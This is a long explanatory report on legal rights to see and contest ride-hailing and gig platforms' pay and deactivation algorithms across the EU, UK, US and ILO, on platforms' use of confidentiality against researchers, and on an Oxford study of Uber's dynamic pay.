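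Article 21 of the Directive lets judges order a platform to disclose any relevant evidence it controls, including confidential information, and requires countries to give judges effective ways to protect confidential information. This resembles the confidential review that the Court of Justice described in the Austrian credit case. The Directive doesn't specify the protective measures, so countries might differ on whether a driver's lawyer and expert can read a fraud formula under a duty of confidence or only the judge can see it.

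Data protection authorities will enforce the rules on software where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. Unions and other bodies with a legitimate interest can bring cases on drivers' behalf.

### Four countries met the deadline

Almost none of this was in force in most of the EU when the deadline passed. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that 23 of the 27 member states had missed it. On 1 December, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted laws, and about half of the rest as still debating bills. The fourth country to meet the deadline appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists alongside those three.

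Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026) reports that a month before the deadline, Germany's upper house was still asking the government for a draft law. France was drafting its law, and Poland had also missed the deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the European Commission had urged governments to write the Directive into national law "swiftly, fully and effectively".

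The delay matters to drivers because a directive can't normally create duties for a private company by itself. Samira can rely on the Italian law if she drives in Milan, but in Berlin she still has to rely on the GDPR. She could perhaps claim compensation from the German state for the delay, but that would not reopen her account.

Stawiska reports that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing ones. By its own terms, the Directive is not a valid ground for reducing workers' existing protection. Bronowicka and Kocher see a different problem in German food delivery's reliance on subcontractors, and would welcome a rule requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. The Directive instead requires countries to give people who work through intermediaries the same protection as everyone else, but couriers may still have trouble finding out which company has the information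 they need.

### Spain: five years of a similar right

Since 2021, employers in every industry in Spain have had to tell works councils, which represent workers, the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or whether workers keep their jobs. Law 12/2021, the "rider law", added this requirement to the Workers' Statute. The law is best known for presuming that food delivery riders are employees.

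The wording is broad, but the Workers' Statute also protects secrecy. Representatives must not reveal information that the company has legitimately given them in confidence. In exceptional cases, the company may withhold specific industrial, financial or commercial secrets if, by objective criteria, disclosure could obstruct its work or seriously harm its finances. A works council can challenge such a refusal in court.

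A few examples suggest that the right is being used. In December 2021 the delivery company Just Eat reached an agreement with Spain's two largest unions that included a joint committee on its algorithms. The 2025 Foundever ruling, which concerned shifts and breaks, shows that some employers still had to be ordered to comply four years after the law passed.

The right is also less useful in ride-hailing than it looks. Many of the Spanish drivers who take Uber trips work for fleet companies that hold the vehicle licences. Their works council can question the fleet company, but Uber runs the software. The Directive's rule on intermediaries should close this sort of gap. While a platform treats its workers as self-employed, as the delivery company Glovo did in Spain for years after 2021, those workers have no works council to exercise the right.

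### The EU's AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes some workplace software as high-risk, including AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour, evaluates their performance or helps decide whether to end their contracts. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already gives them that right. Authorities that inspect a system must protect trade secrets and source code.

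The Act covers only AI, and its recitals exclude software that just carries out rules written entirely by people. It might therefore not cover Samira's reliability score, which makes fixed deductions for cancellations and late pickups, but it would cover a fraud model that learned its weights from past cases. The Platform Work Directive makes no such distinction, which is better for drivers because they can't tell from the app which kind of software is being used.

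The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its high-risk rules. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for workplace systems to as late as 2 December 2027.

The Omnibus proposals on access requests and automated decisions had not become law by early December 2026. If they pass, platform drivers in countries that have implemented the Directive should lose less than people like CK, the Austrian credit customer, because the drivers' right to an explanation under Article 11 of the Directive doesn't depend on Article 22 of the GDPR or on their reason for asking.

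### The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act

British drivers started the Amsterdam litigation, but the UK has moved away from the rule they relied on. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, but they must give each person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

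The British approach makes it easier for a platform to close accounts automatically, provided it deals with the driver properly afterwards. The EU Directive requires a person to make the decision before the platform closes an account. The British approach is cheaper for companies and lets them stop fraud immediately, but an honest driver whose account is closed loses income until someone reviews the case.

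Under the Act, anyone assessing whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision must consider how far it relied on profiling, which would count against a reviewer who merely confirmed a fraud score. The Act also limits access requests to what a company can find through a reasonable and proportionate search. If the driver and the company disagree about what the driver may see, a judge can inspect the information but can't order its release to the driver before deciding that the driver is entitled to it.

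### An international standard

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, its first treaty on platform work, on 12 June 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Governments, employers' groups and unions, which negotiate and vote on ILO treaties, passed it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

The ILO convention's rules on software resemble those of the EU Directive. According to De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, they cover information about automated systems, written explanations of automated decisions, meaningful human review, and safeguards against unfair suspension and deactivation. The treaty protects platform workers whether or not they are employees, though some provisions let countries adapt the protection to a worker's status. De Stefano, who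 assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, acknowledges that the text contains significant compromises.

Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains that the Convention binds only countries that ratify it, once it has come into force, and that its practical effect will depend on national laws. It also asks why a warehouse worker should have weaker safeguards than a driver if software monitors both equally closely. For ride-hailing, the Convention could matter most outside Europe. Ola's drivers in India can't rely on the EU Directive, but they would have a basis for demanding similar rules if India ratified the Convention.

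### Colorado and Seattle

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws, so states and cities have written their own. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-075, passed in 2024, requires ride-hailing companies to show the driver, after a trip, what the rider paid and what the driver received. They must also show riders how much of their payment went to the driver. In Colorado, Samira would see Lena's €24 next to her own €15.60 and could work out the 35% take rate. The law also requires a written policy on deactivation and a way to challenge a deactivation.

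The Colorado law requires platforms to disclose how each fare was split, but not the pricing software that produced the split. A platform can object that the split on a single trip is misleading because its share also pays for insurance and other costs, but it is free to explain that to drivers. A competitor would learn little from one receipt, though drivers who pooled thousands of receipts could show how the platform's share varied by time and place.

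Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance goes further on account closures but leaves out ride-hailing drivers. It protects people who work through delivery apps such as Uber Eats and Instacart. The city council passed it by six votes to two in August 2023 (Seattle City Council, *Ordinance No. 126878*, 2023), and it took effect on 1 January 2025.

In Seattle, companies must give workers a written deactivation policy specific enough for them to understand what counts as a violation "and how to avoid violating the policy". Platforms argue that drivers who know the rules could game them, but Seattle's requirement is meant to let workers change their behaviour in response to the rules. Before closing an account, a company must normally investigate fairly and show that the violation probably happened. If the alleged misconduct is egregious, such as threatening a customer, the company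 can act first and investigate afterwards, usually within 14 days.

The ordinance also bars companies from closing an account because a worker turned down offers, or solely because of average customer ratings, which the council thought were highly likely to reflect racial bias. A company may still act on ratings together with other evidence, such as customers' written comments. Workers who contest a closure are entitled to the relevant records, and companies must send certain records to the city every quarter, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. The quarterly records might become public under the test that the state's supreme court applied to Uber and Lyft's trip data in 2018.

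Seattle has enforced an earlier law on pay disclosure for independent contractors. In July 2025, Uber Eats agreed to pay $15 million to settle two investigations, one under that law and the other under the city's minimum pay rules (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, 2025).

| Law | What the platform discloses | To whom | How it handles secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Main parameters and their relative importance; reasons for decisions; average hours and income | Drivers, representatives and authorities, in different detail | No trade secret exception in the disclosure list; judges can order and protect confidential evidence |
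| Spain's Law 12/2021 | Parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms | Works councils | Representatives keep confidences; companies can withhold secrets in exceptional cases |
| EU AI Act | Use of high-risk AI; its role in a decision | Workers, representatives and people affected | Authorities must protect trade secrets and code |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Information about significant automated decisions | The person affected | A judge can inspect disputed data privately |
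| ILO Convention No. 193 | Information on automated systems; written explanations | Platform workers, with details left to national law | Depends on national law |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 24-075 | The rider's payment and the driver's share; deactivation policy | Drivers and, for the split, riders | Requires figures for each trip, not the pricing formula |
| Seattle's deactivation ordinance | Deactivation policy; records behind a closure | Delivery workers; the city receives quarterly records | Requires rules and records, not code |

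### Is a compelled explanation a violation of free speech?

Uber and Instacart sued to block the Seattle ordinance shortly before it took effect. They mainly argued that it violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution by compelling them to write and publish a policy and dictating its content. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to tell people, including companies, what to say. Unlike a trade secret claim, this objection can apply even to information with no commercial value, so a company that lost a trade secret argument could still raise it.

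Uber also objected on practical grounds, telling the trial court that the law would force it to keep unsafe or unreliable couriers on its platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Fail to Block Seattle Courier Deactivation Rules* (2025). It later said that problem couriers had stayed longer and harmed thousands of orders, Legal Newsline reported. These complaints concern the limits on closing accounts more than the duty to explain closures, and the companies did not challenge the ban on unwarranted closures in their appeal.

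The trial judge refused to suspend the law. In the Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), decided on 4 March, two of the three appeal judges agreed with that refusal on the free speech claim. Writing for them, Judge Clifton reasoned that the ordinance regulates companies' conduct in closing accounts, and that any effect on speech is incidental. Similarly, a law against racial discrimination regulates conduct even though it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

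Clifton then reasoned that even if the ordinance did regulate speech, the speech would be commercial, which has weaker protection. Under a Supreme Court test from 1985, the government can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its service if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. Clifton thought a deactivation policy met the test, since workers can learn from it what could make them lose their income, and it fits on a single web page. The companies also remained free to add that they disagreed with the city's rules.

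Judge Bennett dissented on this issue. He pointed out that the city can fine a company for failing to publish a proper policy but can't fine it for an unwarranted closure until June 2027, so the duty to publish is not incidental. Clifton answered that workers can already sue over any violation. Bennett agreed that the speech was commercial and that the 1985 test applied, but he doubted that the policy was purely factual, because a company has to balance safety against efficiency when it writes one, and people disagree about that balance. He would have sent the case back for the trial judge to examine this.

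The ordinance plainly compels speech, as Bennett argues, because it requires a written document. Clifton's second argument is stronger. A company that writes "we close accounts after four at-fault collisions in three years" is reporting a rule it applies and doesn't have to say that the rule is wise.

The same appeals court had earlier stopped California from making social media companies report to the state on how they dealt with hate speech and similar material, because the reports would have required them to give opinions on controversial subjects. A letter telling Samira which trips led to her suspension is much closer to Seattle's policy, since it gives one person the facts of one decision. A law that made platforms publish their own judgement of whether their software is fair would be easier to challenge in court.

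The ruling may not be final. It upheld only the denial of a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the rules while the case continued. Uber and Instacart asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, and Seattle opposed the request in June 2026, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

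The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, is considering a law that bars Uber and Lyft from removing drivers from their apps without formal notice or an investigation. A district court has blocked the law, and Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions want the appeals court to lift the block.

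## How have platforms used confidentiality against researchers and auditors?

Most of the new laws require platforms to give information to workers, their representatives or public authorities. University researchers and outside auditors usually have to ask a platform for its data or collect what they can from the app, and the platform's contracts can restrict both.

### Terms that forbid data collection

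Uber's American terms for riders forbid running programs for "scraping, indexing, surveying, or otherwise data mining" its services. Scraping means using software to copy what a website or app displays. A researcher whose program requested a quote for the same journey every minute would probably break the contract, even though any rider may look at each quote. Uber could then close the researcher's account or sue.

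The social network X has a similar ban, and its effects are better documented because EU officials investigated them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) quotes terms that prohibit scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without X's written consent. Researchers told the Commission that university ethics boards were unlikely to approve projects that broke a platform's terms. The ban could therefore stop a study before X enforced it.

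Researchers who obtained data through X's official channel had to sign a different agreement. It barred them from sharing the data, or anything derived from it, with anyone except colleagues who needed it for the research, unless the law required or allowed it. On a strict reading, they couldn't show the data to a journal's reviewers or to another team that wanted to check the result.

In 2023, X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly over scraping. The non-profit had published critical reports about hate speech on X. A US judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that Facebook threatened the research group AlgorithmWatch, where Marsh works, in 2021. A small group may give up a project after such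 a threat, even if it would win in court, because it can't afford the lawyers.

Platforms have good reasons to restrict scraping in general. X cited Clearview, which built a facial recognition service from photographs it had copied from the web. But a platform can ban that kind of copying and still exempt people who study the platform and protect the data they collect.

Auditors face a further difficulty when the company they examine also hires them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to commission independent audits. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) write in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that auditors have mostly limited themselves to checking procedures. They add that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits.

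An auditor who reads source code should expect to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but the agreement becomes a problem when it also covers the findings. Suppose an auditor discovers that 4% of the drivers a platform removes for fraud did nothing wrong. Publishing that figure would not reveal any code, but a broadly worded agreement could still prevent it.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising. Volunteers for their project, the Ad Observatory, installed a browser extension called Ad Observer. The extension copied the advertisements that Facebook showed each volunteer and Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them.

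Facebook said it had acted to stop unauthorised scraping and protect privacy, in line with a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order (Fortune, 2021). It had some reason for caution, because in the Cambridge Analytica scandal an academic's app had collected data about its users' friends without their consent, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's privacy charges. Geek News Central's *FTC Pushes Back Against Facebook's Removal of NYC Ad Observatory* (2021) reports the company's specific complaint that Ad Observer evaded Facebook's detection systems and gathered usernames and links to profiles, some of which were not public.

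Others who had examined the extension disagreed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed it before recommending it and said that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Senator Warner's office (2021) pointed out in a letter that independent researchers had confirmed it collected nothing from outside the advertisement's frame. Most names within that frame would be those of advertisers, and someone who pays to influence voters has a weak claim to anonymity.

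Facebook soon corrected its legal justification, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. It said the researchers had broken its privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order, and not the order itself. The FTC still objected to the original statement. In a letter sent the same week, Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that the order didn't prevent Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest". He hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext. Levine added that it was not the agency's role to settle disputes between Facebook and others, so he did not decide whether Facebook could enforce its terms.

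Two details weaken the privacy explanation. Facebook also cut off the team's access to its archive of political advertisements, which was already available to the public. The researchers also told Fortune that the extension was still sending them data, so Facebook had made the research harder without stopping the collection it objected to.

### The economists who received Uber's data

Uber has given some researchers far more data than they could have collected themselves. Jonathan Hall, an economist at the company, co-wrote several studies based on its internal records. One, written in 2015 with Alan Krueger, a Princeton professor and former adviser to President Obama, found that drivers valued the flexible hours. It put their earnings at about $19 an hour, compared with about $13 for employed taxi drivers, but the Uber figure was before fuel and other costs.

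A 2016 study with Steven Levitt and three other economists estimated that Uber's cheapest private service was worth $6.8 billion more to American riders in 2015 than they paid for it. Another study, covering more than a million drivers, found that women earned about 7% less per hour than men and attributed the gap to driving speed, experience and where people chose to drive.

The Uber Files, internal documents leaked to the Guardian, revealed the terms behind some of this work. *Uber paid academics six-figure sums for research to feed to the media* (Lawrence, 2022) reports that Uber sought out university economists in France and Germany as authorities there were getting stricter with it, and used their research in its lobbying. The French economist Augustin Landier negotiated a fee of €100,000, according to Business Insider's *Uber paid academics up to $100,000 for research* (2022). The report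 was to be "actionable for direct PR to prove Uber's positive economic role", as quoted in ProMarket's *The Uber Files Reveal The Risk of Private Interests Controlling Our Data* (2022). The College Fix's *Uber paid professors to write favorable economic studies* reports that Krueger received about $100,000 and that other academics couldn't examine his data.

The economists can defend the work on several grounds. Hall and Krueger's paper disclosed that Hall was an Uber employee and shareholder and that Krueger had been a paid consultant when they drafted it. A fee does not prove that anyone altered the figures. Nobody outside Uber had comparable records, so the alternative was often a small survey or no study at all. The results were not always flattering to Uber, as the study of women's pay shows.

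A company can influence an honest study by choosing which records to supply. Suppose Samira is online for 40 hours in a week, spends 24 of them driving to or carrying passengers, receives €600 and pays €180 in costs. She earns €25 for each hour of driving, €15 for each hour online, and €10.50 for each hour online after costs. If the platform supplies only her payments and driving time, an honest economist will report €25. Other researchers could correct the omission only if they had the missing records.

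Uber also decides which questions researchers can study with its data. It may give millions of records to an economist studying what riders gain from the service, but none to one studying how often it wrongly closes accounts. ProMarket's *Relationships with Academics Is at the Center of the Uber Files Revelations* (2022) says that Uber offered exclusive data to some academics and attacked contrary studies as baseless. The attacks were sometimes partly right. When a 2018 MIT study put drivers' median profit at $3.37 an hour, Hall objected that it had misread survey answers, and its lead author then raised the estimate to at least $8.55. Uber's records could have produced a much better estimate, but critics couldn't use them.

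The arrangement may also discourage criticism within the profession. An early-career economist who wrote about the leaks to the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2022) asked to remain anonymous and said they felt constrained about criticising colleagues in public.

### Europe's right of access for researchers

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act takes part of the decision about whether to share data away from companies. It gives researchers a right to data that help them study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public safety or fundamental rights. The rules differ depending on whether the data are already public.

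Researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, such as posts and their like counts. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what their research needs. The platform must give access without undue delay. This right has applied to the largest platforms since 2023.

Researchers who want data that only the platform can see, such as records of which users saw a post, must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. If the coordinator approves them as "vetted researchers", it sends the platform a reasoned request and sets the conditions of access, taking account of trade secrets, as Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025) explains.

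The platform can object within 15 days that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". If it objects, it must propose another way of giving the researchers suitable data, and the coordinator decides whether to change the request. One of the Act's recitals says that commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data the research needs, and suggests technical protections instead.

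The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect in October 2025, and there is little experience with them so far. Most of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles many of the requests. The Irish law firm Matheson wrote in 2026 that the regulator had not yet used its power to demand data for vetted researchers and had reportedly rejected one application. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting at which the Commission and national coordinators helped platforms prepare for the first requests. It will not be clear how strictly coordinators judge trade secret objections until they have ruled on some.

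### The cases against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. X, then called Twitter, had run a free programme for academics. After the company ended it, researchers had to buy commercial access, and the relevant tier cost $5,000 a month. Researchers stopped or cancelled more than 100 projects between April and November 2023.

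X then introduced an application form. Marsh and Seiling report that it had accepted only 4.7% of applications by May 2024. X told the Commission that three employees assessed the applications part-time. It rejected some projects because the researchers were outside the EU or because it considered their work too loosely connected to European risks.

X defended its caution by arguing that public posts can reveal sensitive patterns when someone analyses them in bulk, and that competitors or hostile governments might pose as researchers. It also said that the data could give others a commercial advantage, and cited the Trade Secrets Directive. The European Commission replied that X sold the same data to customers, who could include those competitors and governments. X's standard rejection email suggested that applicants look at the paid options. Few of the rejections mentioned privacy or security.

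Researchers have also enforced their right to data themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, applied to X for data to look for coordinated manipulation before Hungary's election in April 2026. X rejected the application on 12 December 2025. A lower court then ruled that the case belonged in Ireland, but on 17 February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) ordered X to provide access to the data until the end of June.

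The order covered only publicly available data, such as the text of posts, likes, replies and public profile information. It gave no access to X's ranking software or internal records. The order matters mainly because the judges held that researchers have a right they can enforce in court, that an organisation can be a researcher even if it has political aims, and that it can sue where it carries out its research.

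X also objected to the organisation's data protection measures. According to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* by Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the two organisations behind the case, X did not specify what was wrong with them. The court found that the application adequately explained who could use the data and how the organisation would secure them. In 2025 the same organisation had lost a similar case about the German election because it had waited too long to sue. A company that draws out its correspondence with an applicant may therefore improve its own chances in court.

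In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that would not forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. It has six months to carry out the plan and must then commission an independent audit. In *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that the board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, partly because of the proposed audit. X is also trying to overturn the fine, with the support of the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

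Approval doesn't guarantee that researchers will get useful data. Bekavac and Palmieri set up test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded the posts the apps showed them, and then looked for those posts through the companies' official research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's tool provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sent to a user's browser. Much of the missing information concerned the platforms' own decisions, such as moderation labels and signs that a platform had reduced a post's reach. Similarly, a ride-hailing platform could give researchers Samira's trips but leave out her fraud score.

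The researchers found these gaps by scraping. X's new terms would remove the ban on scraping, but Bekavac and Palmieri note that X has not promised to stop blocking scrapers by technical means.

### Why these rights don't reach Uber

The data access duties apply only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In September 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported about 25 designated services, including social networks, shopping sites and ChatGPT. The July 2025 list in Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* contained no ride-hailing app.

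Uber might stay outside the rules even if it had enough users. The Act regulates online intermediaries, but in 2017 the Court of Justice treated Uber's Barcelona service as transport, partly because Uber had a decisive influence over drivers' working conditions. Greater control over drivers therefore weakens the argument that researchers can use the Act to study that control.

Even with designation, pay offers and fraud scores would not appear on any public page, so researchers would have to apply for vetted status and connect their project to a systemic risk. A study of whether fraud software discriminates against drivers from ethnic minorities would have a good chance of qualifying, because the Act lists harm to fundamental rights as such a risk, but a study of the take rate might not qualify. For now, researchers studying Uber without its permission have to rely on public records, what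 they observe in the app, or data that drivers obtain and share.

### When is a privacy objection sound?

Ride-hailing records can expose people. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues examined the mobile phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of them. If a platform published the exact starting point and time of every trip, a neighbour who had seen Lena get into a car on a few evenings could find her other journeys, even if the file didn't contain her name. A platform can therefore reasonably refuse to publish such a file.

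That doesn't justify refusing every researcher. A researcher comparing take rates across a city needs only the district and the hour, which reveal far less about Lena. A study of whether drivers avoid particular streets needs more precise locations, but the platform could let approved researchers analyse the records on a secure system without taking copies away. Safeguards work less well when contacting people could itself harm them, as when the Californian regulator wanted contact details for survivors of sexual assault.

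Deleted posts are a harder case. X argued that users may have removed them for good reason, sometimes under a court order. But Bekavac and Palmieri found that between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts they had recorded became unavailable within weeks, often because they broke the platform's rules. Some had already reached millions of people. Researchers who study illegal content or election manipulation need those posts, and could analyse them without naming or quoting private individuals. That would protect users better than leaving the posts on sale to commercial customers.

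A company's other uses of its data are good evidence of how seriously it takes the privacy risk. X sold posts to anyone who could pay, so it had little basis for calling the posts too sensitive to share with academics who had explained how they would protect them. Users may still face some risk, and researchers should still have to meet the Act's conditions. Uber let economists it had chosen study the records of more than a million drivers. It can fairly require its critics to accept the same security rules, but it would need a reason other than privacy to refuse a qualified critic who accepts them.

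## What have outsiders learned about Uber's pay system without its cooperation?

Uber can refuse to give researchers its data, but data protection law entitles drivers to copies of their own records, which they can then share. Computer scientists at Oxford University and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange used records obtained this way to study British drivers before and after Uber introduced dynamic pay, in which an algorithm calculates the pay for each trip. Their study, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), covers 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

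### Pooling the drivers' records

Each driver authorised Worker Info Exchange to send Uber an access request and receive the answer. Uber typically replied with 40 to 45 files from different internal systems. Staff cleaned and joined the files on a laptop that stayed in the group's office, and the researchers worked on a version without names. Fifteen drivers discussed the first charts with the researchers and helped choose what to measure.

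The records included passengers' fares, which the app hides from drivers under dynamic pay and which Uber forbids them to ask about. No trip number linked a fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched the two by their timestamps. This kind of audit would be much harder if a court let a platform withhold exact payment times, as the Amsterdam judges let X withhold the times of its automated actions. Between February 2022 and February 2023 the fare field no longer showed what the passenger had paid, so take rates are missing for the year before the change.

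The researchers took legal advice on whether Uber could sue them over trade secrets or other intellectual property, and concluded that the risk was low. Binns and colleagues write that getting the records often required lawyers and complaints to regulators. In France, Uber refused or only partly met requests for records from Brahim Ben Ali, a former driver from near Lille, according to Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*.

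### Lower pay and longer waits

Before 2023 Uber took a fixed 25% of each fare from British drivers. It introduced dynamic pay in London in February 2023 and, according to drivers, in the rest of the country by that summer.

A driver's hourly pay depends on what counts as working time. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that it includes all the time a driver is logged in and ready to accept trips. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. The researchers calculated hourly pay both ways, adjusting for inflation.

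| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pay | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Including waiting (tribunal's definition) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Excluding waiting (Uber's definition) | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition but by only 3% on Uber's. Dividing pay on the first definition by pay on the second suggests drivers earned money for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% afterwards, so most of the loss came from waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. An extra waiting driver costs Uber almost nothing but makes the queue longer for the others.

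All these figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. The researchers adjusted for inflation using the Retail Prices Index, which usually shows higher inflation than the official consumer index, so the real fall may be somewhat smaller than 14%.

An average can also change because different people are driving, so the researchers looked separately at 114 drivers with records for both years. Of these, 93 earned less per hour in the later year and 21 earned more, and the group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although the group's average fell by £1.45 and the average for all drivers fell by £3.14. This could be because only the figures for all drivers are adjusted for inflation.

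### One take rate, three averages

One driver in the workshops had learned that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber kept the other £32, a take rate of 50%.

Under the old system every trip had the same take rate. Now the rate varies from trip to trip, so it matters how people average it. Here are five invented trips.

| Fare | Driver's pay | Uber keeps | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|
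| £10 | £10.50 | −£0.50 | −5% |
| £12 | £9.00 | £3.00 | 25% |
| £20 | £14.20 | £5.80 | 29% |
| £25 | £16.00 | £9.00 | 36% |
| £40 | £24.00 | £16.00 | 40% |

The mean of the five take rates is 25% and the median is 29%, the same figures that Binns and colleagues found in the real data. But in this example Uber keeps 31% of the total passengers paid (£33.30 of £107), because it takes the largest share of the fare on the most expensive trips.

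The real trips also showed that as the fare rose, Uber's share rose and the driver earned less per minute. Uber kept more than half of some fares, while on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Fewer than half the drivers (46%) still received at least 75% of the fare on average.

Uber can therefore say truthfully that its average take rate is stable and still keep more of the money. The researchers estimated that for each hour a driver spent on trips, Uber kept £8.47 before its other costs in the two years to February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. They don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation, which was high in between, so part of the 38% increase may reflect rising prices.

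### Can drivers still predict their pay?

Drivers told the researchers that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year. The models used more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance, duration and time of day. The predictions were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average.

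A model trained on data from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips in 2022, but one trained on data from 2022 scored −54 on trips in 2023. The researchers concluded that dynamic pay had made experience much less useful to drivers, at least until they could learn the new patterns.

The paper's table of results makes it less certain that the old patterns disappeared. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If the old patterns had disappeared, those models should have failed too. The extreme score for 2023 may be partly due to an unstable model or to the changes in Uber's data fields in 2022.

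Models trained on 2023 data also predicted 2024 pay well, with a score of 0.89, so the new pay isn't random. But that doesn't help Samira much, because she has a few seconds to accept an offer and can't compare it with a million other trips.

### Uber's objections

Uber said it did not recognise the figures, and added that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before (TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) prints the full statement). That total doesn't contradict the study. If drivers' total pay rises by 5% while their total hours rise by 15%, their hourly pay falls by about 9%. Uber could answer the point by publishing average pay per hour logged in.

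Uber also told the BBC, in *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, that some claims were "totally false" and that its average weekly share had been stable for years. The study's mean supports the second statement. Uber added that drivers receive a weekly breakdown of what they and the company earned. But it began showing them an average weekly take rate only around the start of 2025, and a weekly average doesn't show which trips Uber took a 50% cut from.

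Binns and colleagues disagree with Uber about how to count discounts. If the full fare is £20, the passenger uses a £3 voucher and the driver receives £14, the researchers would put Uber's cut at £6, or 30%, because Uber chose to offer the voucher. Uber subtracts the £3, leaving a cut of £3, or 15% of the full fare. Uber's method is better for measuring what the company keeps, and the researchers' method is better for measuring how much of a trip's full price reaches the driver.

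The sample can be criticised more strongly than Uber did in its statement. The 258 drivers are about a quarter of one percent of the 100,000 in Britain, and they volunteered through a campaign group. Drivers whose pay had fallen may have been keener to join, which would exaggerate the share who lost out, and recruiting more volunteers wouldn't fix that. Selection bias is a weaker objection to the findings on take rates, because every trip carried a fixed commission before the change, and afterwards the rates ranged from below zero to above 50%.

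The study also can't show that dynamic pay caused the lower earnings, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge. Uber recruited many drivers in the same period, and passenger demand and traffic changed too.

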